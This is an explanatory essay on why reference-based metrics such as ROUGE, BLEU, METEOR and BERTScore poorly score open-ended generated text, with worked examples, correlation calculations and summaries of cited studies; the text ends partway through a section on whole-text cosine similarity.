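# Why ROUGE, BERTScore and cosine similarity fail to score open-ended generated text

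## What a similarity score is asked to measure

Reference-based similarity metrics score a machine-generated text (the candidate) by its resemblance to a text that someone wrote or chose beforehand as a good answer (the reference). Researchers use these metrics to evaluate systems that translate, summarise, answer questions or hold conversations. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that the two texts share. BERTScore compares the texts token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), using embeddings, the vectors of numbers by which a neural network represents text. Cosine similarity, as a metric for whole texts, is the cosine of the angle between one embedding of the entire candidate and one of the entire reference. Once a reference exists, all three metrics can be computed without a human judge and at almost no cost.

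Suppose someone asks, "How can I fall asleep faster?" and the reference answer is "Avoid coffee after lunch." The answer "Keep your bedroom cool and dark" is sound advice but has no words in common with the reference. "Drink coffee after lunch" is bad advice, yet three of its four words match. A metric that counts shared words therefore scores the bad advice higher. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example for BLEU, an older word-overlap metric. Against the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second keeps the reference's meaning.

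### The proxy assumption

All these metrics rest on the assumption that closeness to the reference can stand in for quality. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos et al., 2002) states it openly for translation: the closer a machine translation is to a professional human one, the better it is. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu et al., 2025) traces the same assumption in the evaluation of summaries, where researchers treat similarity to a human summary as a sign of "human-likeness" and therefore of quality. Researchers then usually expect the score to serve as a proxy for human judgment, as *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia et al., 2025) describes. The proxy is valid if it ranks texts or systems by quality in the same order as competent human judges would.

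The assumption can fail when a good answer differs from the reference. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, a system that writes "East Asian economy" scores much lower if every reference happens to read "economy of East Asia". On their test set of about 500 sentences, a human translator scored only 0.2571 out of 1 against two references and 0.3468 against four. The extra references alone raised the score. *References Matter* reports that human summaries also score low, averaging only about 25 to 29 points out of 100 on one version of ROUGE when scored against other human summaries of the same document.

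A similarity score can also fail in the opposite direction, when a bad answer resembles the reference. The advice to drink coffee is an example. Exact word matching is only part of the cause. Oliva and colleagues point out that embeddings may also represent sentences with opposite meanings as similar, for instance when they differ by a negation.

These failures need different remedies. Adding references or loosening the matching gives good answers a better chance of scoring well. Neither does much to lower the scores of wrong answers that resemble a reference, and extra references may even give those answers more texts to resemble.

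Papineni and colleagues argued that BLEU has to match human judgment only on average over a whole test set, not on each sentence. If the metric treats all systems alike, and the references come from several translators with different styles, unfair penalties on single sentences should cancel out in comparisons between systems. This argument is reasonable as long as the errors fall evenly across systems. But a system's average will be too low if it habitually phrases good answers in its own way, and too high if it habitually gets one figure wrong in an otherwise standard sentence.

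### Origin and present use

IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 because human evaluation of translations could take weeks or months, while developers needed to see the effect of changes they made daily. The name stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy", meaning a substitute for human judges when they are too slow. Its first trial covered three commercial translation programs and two human translators. The scores correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of English speakers and at 0.96 with those of bilingual judges. These correlations are high, but they rest on only five points, with both humans far above all three programs. Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE for summaries in 2004. BERTScore appeared in 2019 and replaced exact matches with comparisons between embeddings; Zhang and colleagues tested it on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. Each metric earned its reputation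 on particular tasks, and Oliva and colleagues note that researchers often overlook this when they apply it to other tasks.

The metrics remain very common. *References Matter*, by Casola and colleagues, reviewed the summarization papers in the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, EMNLP and INLG) and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%. Both figures slightly understate how often papers that evaluate model output use these metrics, because the count includes some papers that don't evaluate any.

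For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract information from 14,171 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with the main text-generation tasks. About 95% of these used automatic metrics. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the translation papers and was also the most common automatic metric in dialogue research, although it was not designed for dialogue. The share of papers using LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare texts, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. These judges have mostly supplemented the older metrics rather than replaced them. Yang and colleagues call the persistence of word-overlap scores "metric inertia" and attribute part of it to datasets that supply a single reference for each input, which makes an overlap score the easiest to compute.

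In a sample of 50 papers checked by hand, only 21% to 36% of the mentions of a metric specified the quality it was supposed to capture, such as fluency or factual accuracy. In the rest, the score stood for quality in general.

### From fixed to open tasks

The proxy assumption does more harm in some tasks than in others. Comparing strings works well for questions with a short factual answer. Nearly every good answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", for example, contains the word "Canberra". Oliva and colleagues find word-overlap metrics most useful where the output is short or has to match the reference closely. Translation allows a little more variation, since the source sentence settles what to say but leaves the translator some freedom in how to say it. Advice, stories, explanations and conversation allow much more. They are cases of open-ended generation, in which many answers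 that differ in wording and content are acceptable. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, regard this openness as the main reason why evaluating generated text is hard.

Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, measured part of this range. They used four datasets, three in English and one of English-to-German translations, with at least five human-written texts for each input. They then measured how much pairs of texts for the same input differed in words, grammatical structure and meaning. People varied little when they translated or simplified a sentence. Their stories shared much of their basic grammar but differed far more in words and meaning. Replies in a conversation varied most in all three respects, and many pairs had no words in common.

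How the datasets were collected may have affected the order of the last two tasks. Story writers on the Reddit forum that supplied the data could read one another's work, while some dialogue writers wrote several replies each and could deliberately vary them. I don't expect these details to account for the wide gap between these tasks and translation.

Giulianelli and colleagues distinguish variation in what a speaker sets out to communicate from variation in how the speaker words it. Translation nearly fixes the content, so a reference mainly misses alternative wordings. Conversation leaves the content open as well, so even a handful of references cannot cover everything a sensible person might say. If a question has two equally good answers and the reference contains one of them, a system that picks either at random will match it half the time. With fifty equally good answers, it will match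 one time in fifty, and differences in score among good candidates then reflect little more than which answer each system happened to pick.

Opinion questions are among the more open-ended. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) collected questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit and the direct replies to them. The 11,528 questions analyzed had a median of 14 direct replies and a mean of 56. *RECOM* treats these replies as a record of what a community answered and warns that a popular opinion may not be correct, so even a perfect measure of similarity to them would measure agreement with that community.

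Explanations and mathematical proofs can be written correctly in many ways, but a small error can make them wrong. Two correct proofs of a theorem may follow different routes and use different notation, while a single reversed inequality can invalidate a proof that otherwise copies the reference word for word. Similarity to a reference can therefore be low for a correct text and high for an incorrect one.

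### Correlation, agreement and effect size

Researchers compare a score with human ratings to find out whether it is a valid proxy. The invented figures below illustrate the usual ways to measure agreement between the two. Three systems each answer two prompts, people rate every answer from 1 to 10, and a metric scores it from 0 to 100. The reference for prompt 2 has unusual wording, which lowers the metric's score for every answer to that prompt.

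| System | Prompt 1: people | Prompt 1: metric | Prompt 2: people | Prompt 2: metric | Average: people | Average: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 3 | 20 | 2.5 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 60 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 35 |
| C | 6 | 90 | 7 | 50 | 6.5 | 70 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). For the six individual answers it is 0.39. Kendall correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Six answers form 15 pairs, and the metric's order matches people's in 9 pairs and reverses it in 6, so the Kendall correlation is (9 − 6)/15, or 0.2.

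Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the text that people prefer. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement on average. Researchers normally compute it for answers to the same prompt. The metric agrees with people on five of the table's six such pairs, or 83%, and disagrees on systems A and B at prompt 2.

These item-level calculations compare the metric with human judgments text by text. A system-level calculation first averages each system's scores and then correlates the averages. Here the Pearson correlation rises to 0.92 and the Kendall correlation to 1, because the odd reference for prompt 2 lowers all three systems' scores without changing their order. Papineni and colleagues relied on this cancellation. A metric can therefore rank systems correctly and still be unreliable for individual answers.

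Item-level correlations also depend on how one groups the texts, so a correlation reported without its grouping is hard to interpret. For the scores in the table, the Pearson correlation is 0.86 when calculated within each prompt and averaged. Within each system it is −1, because the answer people preferred always received the lower score. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 12 combinations of grouping and coefficient, using 32 metrics and six collections of human ratings, and found that the choice changes which metrics rank higher. They use "item level" only for the within-system calculation, a narrower use than the one above.

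Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups. Systems C and A differ by 40 points on the metric and the pooled standard deviation is about 22, so d is about 1.8. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Krishnappa and colleagues prefer d to tests of statistical significance because, with more than 11,000 questions, even trivial differences pass such tests.

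They apply it to two comparisons. Real-versus-random separation, which they call "validity", is the distance between a metric's scores for true pairs and its random baseline, the score it gives when candidates are compared with references from other prompts. System separation, which they call "discriminative power", is the distance between the scores of two systems. Neither calculation uses human ratings, so a large d shows that a metric separates two sets of texts, but not whether people would prefer the higher-scoring set.

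## How n-gram overlap is counted and what it misses

ROUGE and BLEU count the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a candidate shares with a reference. For example, "lowest common multiple" contains three 1-grams (the single words), two 2-grams ("lowest common" and "common multiple") and one 3-gram. The metrics differ mainly in what they divide the count by, which determines how a candidate's length affects its score.

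### ROUGE

Lin, in *ROUGE*, defined ROUGE-N as recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also appear in the candidate. Many researchers now report F1 instead, which combines recall with precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also appear in the reference. For a single reference:

Recall = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference

Precision = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the candidate

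F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Each occurrence of an n-gram can match only once. If the candidate contains "the" three times and the reference contains it once, ROUGE counts one match. With several references, ROUGE compares the candidate with each one and keeps the highest score.

Instead of n-grams, ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is the same length divided by the number of words in the candidate. Lin gives the example of the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one 2-gram with it, "the gunman", so they get the same ROUGE-2 score. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to "police kill the gunman", which has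 three of the reference's four words in order, and 0.5 to "the gunman kill police", which has two.

For longer texts, Lin's version of ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence. It counts the reference words that belong to a longest common subsequence with at least one candidate sentence. Reordering the candidate's sentences therefore doesn't change the score.

### BLEU

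BLEU is based on precision. Papineni and colleagues noticed that simple precision would give a perfect score to the candidate "the the the the the the the" if the reference were "The cat is on the mat", since all seven words occur in it. They therefore clipped the count: a word can match only as many times as it occurs in a single reference. "The" occurs twice there, so the clipped precision is 2/7. The full formula combines the clipped precisions for n-grams of one to four words (p₁ to p₄) with a brevity penalty (BP):

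BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference, or of the reference closest to it in length if there are several. The two-word candidate "of the" can have perfect precision against a long reference that contains the phrase. If that reference has 16 words, the penalty multiplies the candidate's score by about 0.001.

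Recall would also have solved this problem, but Papineni and colleagues rejected it because BLEU pools several references, and a candidate could raise its recall by combining their synonyms. If the references read "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate with the highest recall is "I always invariably perpetually do". Banerjee and Lavie (2005) argued in *METEOR* that leaving recall out was a mistake. Across seven Chinese-to-English translation systems, a small sample, single-word recall correlated with human ratings at 0.94, compared with 0.82 for BLEU and 0.75 for single-word precision.

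BLEU multiplies its four n-gram precisions, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. This rarely happens over a large test set, because BLEU adds up the matches from all sentences before dividing. It often happens when researchers score a single sentence, and Banerjee and Lavie warn that such scores can be meaningless.

### A worked example

A school test asks for the lowest common multiple of 12 and 15. The correct answer is 60, but a student who multiplies the two numbers gets 180. An error explanation is a sentence stating the misconception behind a particular wrong answer. The reference and candidate A below are explanations of 180 from *DiVERT* (Fernandez, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2024). Candidate B is the reference with one word changed.

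- Reference: "Believes finding the product of two numbers gives their lowest common multiple"
- Candidate A: "Confuses the product of the two numbers with the LCM"
- Candidate B: "Believes finding the sum of two numbers gives their lowest common multiple"

Candidate A describes the same error as the reference. Candidate B describes a student who adds the numbers and answers 27, so it does not explain 180.

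The reference has 12 words and A has 10. They share five: "the", "product", "of", "two" and "numbers". "The" occurs three times in A but counts once. The five words appear in the same order in both texts, so the longest common subsequence is also five words long. Of A's nine 2-grams, three match: "the product", "product of" and "two numbers". B shares 11 of its 12 words with the reference, and only the two 2-grams that contain "sum" fail to match.

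| Metric | A: precision | A: recall | A: F1 | B: precision | B: recall | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 5/10 | 5/12 | 0.45 | 11/12 | 11/12 | 0.92 |
| ROUGE-2 | 3/9 | 3/11 | 0.30 | 9/11 | 9/11 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 5/10 | 5/12 | 0.45 | 11/12 | 11/12 | 0.92 |

The BLEU scores of A and B are further apart. A shares one 3-gram with the reference ("the product of") and no 4-gram, so its score is 0. B's four precisions are 11/12, 9/11, 7/10 and 5/9, which give a BLEU score of 0.73. All four metrics score B, the wrong explanation, much higher than A.

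### Wording, weight and meaning

Much of A's low score comes from one abbreviation. If A ended in "lowest common multiple" instead of "LCM", its ROUGE-1 F1 would rise from 0.45 to 0.67, although the meaning would be the same. Synonyms and different sentence structures lower the score in the same way, and in long texts these differences add up. *WILSON* (2026), a study of computer-written pathology reports, notes that BLEU approaches zero on long texts with a single reference unless the wording closely follows the reference. The score then measures how closely a report copies the reference's phrasing and is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right.

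Overlap is a rough measure even of similarity in meaning. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) compared metrics with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. The correlation was 0.47 for ROUGE and 0.31 for BLEU, while a neural model built for the task reached 0.92. Because the raters judged only similarity, the low correlations for ROUGE and BLEU reflect a weakness in measuring similarity, separate from any failure to measure quality.

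Every word also has the same weight. In the example, B loses one match out of twelve by replacing "product" with "sum", and it would lose the same by replacing "gives" with "yields", which is harmless. A wrong word also lowers the score less in a longer text. In a 100-word explanation that otherwise copies the reference, one wrong word lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.01 and ROUGE-2 by about 0.02. Inserting "not" lowers ROUGE-1 even less, since all the reference's words remain. ROUGE-1 F1 is still 0.96 for a 12-word reference and 0.995 for a 100-word one.

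*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) shows the same pattern in translation. It kept each candidate fixed, damaged its reference in different ways, and measured the change in chrF, a metric that counts runs of characters instead of words. Typos that left the meaning intact lowered the score by an average of 19.7 points out of 100, while adding or removing a negation lowered it by 5.3. The typos affected between 30% and 90% of the reference, and even at 30% they lowered the score by 13 points. The score therefore followed the amount of text that changed, and the change in meaning had little effect on it. The result should also hold for errors in candidates, because changing either text removes matches.

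Negation can also affect comparisons between systems. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) ranked the systems in an annual translation competition by human ratings and by three overlap metrics, once on sentences with negation and once on sentences without it. For many language pairs, the metrics' rankings matched the human rankings less closely on the sentences with negation, and BLEU did worst overall. Sentences with negation may differ in other ways, such as length, so negation may not explain the whole difference.

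N-gram overlap only partly accounts for word order. ROUGE-1 ignores it completely, so "the gunman kill police" gets a perfect score against "police killed the gunman" if "killed" and "kill" count as the same word. ROUGE-2 and BLEU check order only within short runs of words. Moving a whole paragraph of an argument so that the conclusion comes before its premises would lose only the n-grams that cross the paragraph's edges.

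None of the formulas measures whether a statement is true or follows from the one before. Their only inputs are the candidate and the reference, so repeating a mistake in the reference raises a candidate's score. Such mistakes are common even in professional work. Kim and colleagues examined nine sets of human reference translations from 2022 to 2024, in which expert annotators had marked errors. Depending on the set, 19% to 87% of the segments contained at least one error.

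### The effect of length

If the reference answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Canberra", the candidate "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6. Its F1 is therefore 0.29, compared with 1 for the one-word answer "Canberra".

Researchers who study hallucinations (false statements by language models) often label an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L F1 is below 0.3, a practice that *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines. The six-word answer above would be labeled wrong under this rule. In general, if an answer of n words contains the whole of an m-word reference in order, its F1 is 2m/(m + n), which is at least 0.3 only if the answer is at most about 5.7 times as long as the reference. A 100-word answer could therefore pass only with a reference of 18 words or more, however accurate it was. In line with this calculation, *The Illusion of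 Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens from one Mistral model consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were correct.

Three people also labelled 200 of that model's answers. The ROUGE threshold had an agreement score of 0.14 with their labels, and an LLM judge had 0.72. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers.

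Much of the trouble comes from the fixed threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* also tested how well the metrics rank answers, using the LLM judge's labels as the standard. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, ROUGE scores the correct one higher about 88% of the time for a Llama model and 83% for the Mistral model. BLEU does so 62% and 68% of the time. ROUGE can therefore rank answers to short factual questions fairly well even where its threshold mislabels many of them.

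Recall has the opposite bias from precision, because adding words to a candidate can raise recall but never lower it. A rambling answer that includes most of the reference's words will have high recall. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) says that long texts can inflate ROUGE and BLEU by repeating pieces of the reference. To keep lengths similar, it kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked language models to write summaries of 100 words.

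ROUGE counts a repeated word as a match only as many times as it appears in the reference, so further repetition leaves recall unchanged and lowers F1. Repetition can raise BLEU, however, by making a short candidate long enough to avoid the brevity penalty. If a reference has 20 different words and the candidate is its first ten, all the candidate's n-grams match, but the penalty reduces its BLEU score to 0.37. Writing the same ten words twice roughly halves the precisions but removes the penalty, which raises the score to 0.46.

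The brevity penalty also lowers the scores of concise answers. An answer half as long as the reference can score at most 0.37, even if it leaves out nothing important. Papineni and colleagues softened the penalty by comparing total lengths across a test set, but this still penalizes a system that is concise throughout.

### Stemming, synonyms and longer n-grams

Stemming reduces words to a common stem, so "kill" matches "killed", but it doesn't match synonyms. It doesn't change candidate A's score, because none of A's unmatched words shares a stem with a word in the reference. Lin found that stemming made little difference to how well ROUGE agreed with human judgments of single-document news summaries.

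Removing very common words such as "the" and "of" sometimes helped far more. On 100-word summaries of several documents from a 2001 evaluation, it raised the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human ratings from 0.48 to 0.86. That gain came from comparing systems by their average scores. Removing "the", "of", "their" and "with" does not fix the scores for the explanation of 180, where A then gets 0.43 and B gets 0.89. Many lists of words to remove also include "not", and removing it makes a sentence identical to its negation.

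METEOR, the metric Banerjee and Lavie introduced, goes further by matching synonyms. It pairs each word of the candidate with at most one word of the reference, first by exact form, then by stem, and finally by looking for synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. From the matched words it computes precision (P) and recall (R), with most of the weight on recall, and then applies a penalty for broken word order:

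Score = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matches)³)

A chunk is a group of matched words that are next to each other in both texts. Fewer chunks mean a smaller penalty.

Each kind of matching brought a small improvement. On translations from Arabic, the average correlation with human ratings of individual sentences rose from 0.31 with exact matching to 0.33 with stems and 0.35 with synonyms. On translations from Chinese, it rose from 0.29 to 0.32 and then 0.33. These correlations are still weak, which Banerjee and Lavie attribute partly to disagreement among the human judges.

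Synonym matching helps little in the worked example. "LCM" means "lowest common multiple", but METEOR pairs single words, so it cannot match one word with three. If common words can match, A has five matches in two chunks ("the product of" and "two numbers") and scores 0.41, while B scores 0.91.

Critical errors still lower the score only slightly. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) describes a machine translation of a social media post that dropped the "not" from "may God not forgive you", turning a curse into a blessing. METEOR gave it 0.91, compared with 0.99 for the correct translation. Later versions of METEOR give less weight to grammatical words, which is sensible for "the" but further reduces the penalty for a missing "not".

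Counting longer n-grams helps detect scrambled word order, but the best length depends on the task. Papineni and colleagues found that n-grams of up to four words agreed best with English-speaking judges. In Lin's tests on 100-word summaries of single documents from 2001, the correlation with human judgments was 0.76 for ROUGE-1, 0.84 for ROUGE-2 and 0.65 for ROUGE-9. On summaries of about ten words, it fell steadily from 0.96 for ROUGE-1 to 0.75 for ROUGE-2 and 0.51 for ROUGE-9. Oliva and colleagues cite work on scientific articles in which ROUGE-3 agreed best with human judgments.

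Longer n-grams also penalize rewording more, since one different word breaks every n-gram that contains it. Lin's ROUGE-S is meant to avoid this by counting pairs of words that appear in the same order with any gap between them, but it gives A 0.18 and B 0.83. No choice of n puts A, the right explanation, ahead, because B has more matching n-grams at every length from one word to eight, and neither has any from nine words on.

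## How embedding metrics compare texts and what they miss

ROUGE and BLEU give no credit for "LCM" where the reference has "lowest common multiple". Embedding metrics can, because they compare vectors instead of spellings, and expressions with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. BERTScore compares the texts token by token, while whole-text cosine similarity first reduces each text to a single vector. Both give credit for many paraphrases that word overlap misses, so fewer good answers score too low. They help much less with wrong answers that score too high, because the wrong word often has a vector close to that of the right one.

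### How BERTScore works

BERTScore passes the candidate and the reference separately through a pretrained language model such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa. These models learn by predicting words hidden in ordinary text. The model produces one vector for each token, called a contextual embedding. This vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" has different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank".

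The metric then computes the cosine between every reference token and every candidate token. For two vectors x and y, this is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) ÷ (|x| × |y|)

The results form a matrix. The one below uses invented cosines for the reference "Avoid coffee after lunch" and the candidate "Skip afternoon caffeine".

| Reference token | Skip | afternoon | caffeine | Highest in row |
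|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| coffee | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| after | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| lunch | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Highest in column | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 | |

Recall is the average of the highest cosines in the rows, and precision is the average of the highest cosines in the columns. F1 combines them as it does for ROUGE:

Recall = (0.90 + 0.93 + 0.87 + 0.89) ÷ 4 = 0.898

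Precision = (0.90 + 0.89 + 0.93) ÷ 3 = 0.907

F1 = 0.902

This procedure is called greedy matching because it finds the best match for each token without regard to the other tokens. Two tokens can therefore have the same match, as "after" and "lunch" both match "afternoon" here.

ROUGE-1 would give this candidate 0. However, the bad advice "Drink coffee after lunch" still gets a higher BERTScore. Suppose that "Drink" has a cosine of 0.85 with "Avoid", and that the three repeated words have cosines of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98 with the same words in the reference, just short of 1 because the different first word changes their context. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.945.

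Users can also give rare words more weight. A token's weight, called its inverse document frequency (idf), is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. With natural logarithms, a word found in one reference out of ten has a weight of 2.3, and one found in one out of a thousand has a weight of 6.9. Like the word weights in later versions of METEOR, idf can shrink the penalty for a missing "not". Zhang and colleagues found that idf sometimes helped a little in translation and sometimes didn't help.

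### What the original tests covered

Most of the evidence for BERTScore came from translation. Zhang and colleagues compared the average F1 of 149 systems from a 2018 competition with their human ratings. The systems translated seven languages into and out of English. In twelve of the fourteen language directions, the Pearson correlation was between 0.967 and 0.999. BLEU's correlations were already between 0.947 and 0.995 in the same twelve, so there was little room for improvement. Both exceptions involved Turkish. For translation from Turkish into English, with only five systems, the correlation was 0.50 for BERTScore and 0.66 for BLEU.

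BERTScore's advantage over BLEU was clearer for individual sentences. For translation into English, its Kendall correlations with human judgments ranged from 0.26 to 0.55, while BLEU's ranged from just under 0.15 to 0.42. Without ties, a correlation of 0.55 means that the metric and people put about 78% of pairs in the same order, and 0.26 means about 63%, so BERTScore was still an unreliable guide to single sentences for some languages.

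Image captions allow more freedom, because people may mention different things in the same picture. The test covered twelve captioning systems, with about five reference captions per image. People judged what share of each system's captions were at least as good as a human-written one. BERTScore's F1 had a correlation of only 0.32 with that share. Recall alone reached 0.89, or 0.92 with idf weighting, while precision had a correlation of −0.11. One plausible reason is that a caption loses precision when it mentions something true that no reference mentions. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommended F1 overall, and it was the most reliable version for translation.

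The BERTScore paper also tested word order on pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". It reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. BERTScore reached 0.69, against 0.53 for BLEU and 0.54 for ROUGE-L. Context does help BERTScore detect swapped roles, but it still scored a false paraphrase above a true one in almost a third of comparisons.

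None of these tests involved more open tasks such as advice, stories or conversation.

### Why scores bunch near the top

Even the unrelated words in the matrix above, such as "after" and "caffeine", have a cosine of 0.78. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Zhang and colleagues noticed that real scores fall in only a small part of the range from −1 to 1 and suggested that the geometry of the embeddings might be the cause. In many models the vectors all point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy.

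A simplified model shows the effect. Suppose that every vector has length 1 and that all vectors have one component in common, which accounts for a share s of their squared length. The cosine between two of them is then

cosine = s + (1 − s) × c

where c is the cosine between the parts that differ. If s is 0.8, two tokens whose remaining parts are completely unrelated (c = 0) still have a cosine of 0.8. Greedy matching raises the scores further, because it keeps only the highest value in each row and column.

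To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues made a million pairs of random sentences from the web for each language and model, and took the average BERTScore of these pairs as a baseline. They then rescale each score:

Rescaled score = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

With a baseline of 0.82, a score of 0.86 becomes 0.04 ÷ 0.18, or 0.22. So a raw score that looks high is less than a quarter of the way from unrelated text to an exact copy. The raw scores for the two pieces of sleep advice, 0.902 and 0.945, become 0.46 and 0.69. Rescaling widens the gap between them, but because it is linear, it doesn't change their order or the metric's correlation with human ratings.

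A BERTScore means little unless the paper says whether it is rescaled. In an example on the software's page at PyPI, a repository for Python programs, the same texts get an F1 of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it, which implies a baseline of about 0.83.

A score of zero on the new scale corresponds to unrelated sentences, so a wrong answer on the right topic can still score well above zero. Random web sentences may also differ in length and style from the texts under evaluation. Krishnappa and colleagues avoided this mismatch by measuring a baseline on their own Reddit data.

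### How one wrong token hides among many right ones

BERTScore greedily matches each token, even a wrong one, to the most similar token in the other text, then averages the similarities. Suppose a candidate and a reference each have n tokens and all but one match perfectly. If the wrong token's closest match has a cosine similarity of s, BERTScore falls by (1 − s)/n, while ROUGE-1 would fall by 1/n.

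The loss is small because the similarity s tends to be high for words that can reverse a meaning. "Product" and "sum", "seven" and "eight", and "he" and "she" appear in similar sentences, so a model that learns from context gives them similar vectors. With s at 0.85, one wrong word in a 12-word explanation lowers the raw score by 0.0125. A correct paraphrase in which every token has a best match of 0.95 loses 0.05, four times as much. The problem comes from averaging the scores and from the similarity of the vectors, so allowing each token only one partner would not fix it. In "Drink coffee after lunch", every word already has its own partner.

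Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) measured the size of such losses in *DEMETR*. They took 1,000 single-sentence machine translations into English and introduced one error at a time, of 35 kinds. BERTScore gave the damaged version a lower score in 98% of the pairs, compared with 79% for BLEU and 67% for ROUGE-2, but some of the drops were tiny. Karpinska and colleagues expressed each drop as a fraction of the drop from replacing the whole translation with a full stop. By this measure, the drop was 0.044 for a wrong number, 0.067 for a wrong gender and 0.33 for putting the sentence in lower case, which was more than seven times the drop for a wrong number.

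A tiny drop in score is enough to detect an error when two sentences are otherwise identical. But evaluators usually compare answers that also differ in wording, which can change the score more than the error does.

### Wrong translations that outscored correct ones

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested this with German sentences that each had a faulty machine translation, a human correction of it, and an independent human translation. One faulty translation read "Women in Burkina Faso are branded as witches, usually some common social features", with "who" and "have" missing.

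The comparison was run in two ways. In the first, the independent translation was the reference, and BERTScore had to rank the corrected version above the faulty output. It did so in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of error. In the second, the corrected version was the reference, and BERTScore had to rank the independent translation above the faulty output, which now shared most of its wording with the reference. Its accuracy fell to between 44% and 50%, no better than guessing, for every kind of error except untranslated words, where it was 73%. BLEU's accuracy was below 13% for every kind of error.

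The task was deliberately hard, and some categories contained only 14 or 16 sentences. But the situation can arise in practice, since editors sometimes produce references by correcting machine output.

The results were milder on a separate set of German sentences, each chosen for a particular grammatical difficulty. BERTScore ranked the correct translation first 75.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. It made no mistakes on ambiguous words, where a wrong translation usually contains an obviously different word, but it was right only 42.9% of the time on function words (small grammatical words such as "or" and "not"). In one function-word example, the reference was "You're crazy, aren't you?", the correct alternative was "You're crazy, right?" and the incorrect one was "You're crazy, or?".

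BERTScore did better on essays by learners of English. Hanna and Bojar had eleven corrected versions of each sentence, from different annotators. They used one as the reference and put some of the learner's errors back into another. The average score fell as the number of errors rose, but with five errors it was still 0.81, while pairs of correct translations in the machine translation test averaged only 0.59. The learners' sentences scored higher because every version was an edit of the same original, whereas the two correct translations differed in style.

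### Stress tests with artificial errors

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added artificial errors to good texts and checked whether the average score fell. BERTScore passed most of the tests, but any drop in the average score counted as a pass, even if it didn't match the seriousness of the error.

BERTScore's F1 did not fall when the ends of news summaries were cut off. Human summaries of the same article tend to resemble one another most at the beginning, so removing the end raised precision enough to cancel the loss of recall. Recall used alone would register that loss, but it rises when a system submits the entire article as its summary. In a test of this, recall rose from 0.27 to 0.33, while F1 fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

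He and colleagues also wrote a program that searched for harmful changes BERTScore would not penalise. It took good translations from German and repeatedly deleted or replaced a token, each time keeping the change that left the score highest. The changes it found included "a" to "an", "seven" to "eight" and "he" to "they". In the examples they printed, the score rose by between 0.2% and 0.5%, so a translation could score higher after a change that made the number of people in a story wrong.

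These examples don't show how often the effect occurs. When He and colleagues turned the changes into general rules and applied them to all the translations, the effect held for only some sentences. Together with the *DEMETR* results, this suggests that BERTScore usually penalises a wrong number, but the penalty is so small that minor side effects on the other matches can cancel it.

### Reducing a whole text to one vector

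Whole-text cosine similarity also starts with a neural network that produces a vector for each token. It then reduces these vectors to one, a step called pooling, commonly by averaging them or using the vector of one special token. The score is a single cosine between the candidate's pooled vector and the reference's.

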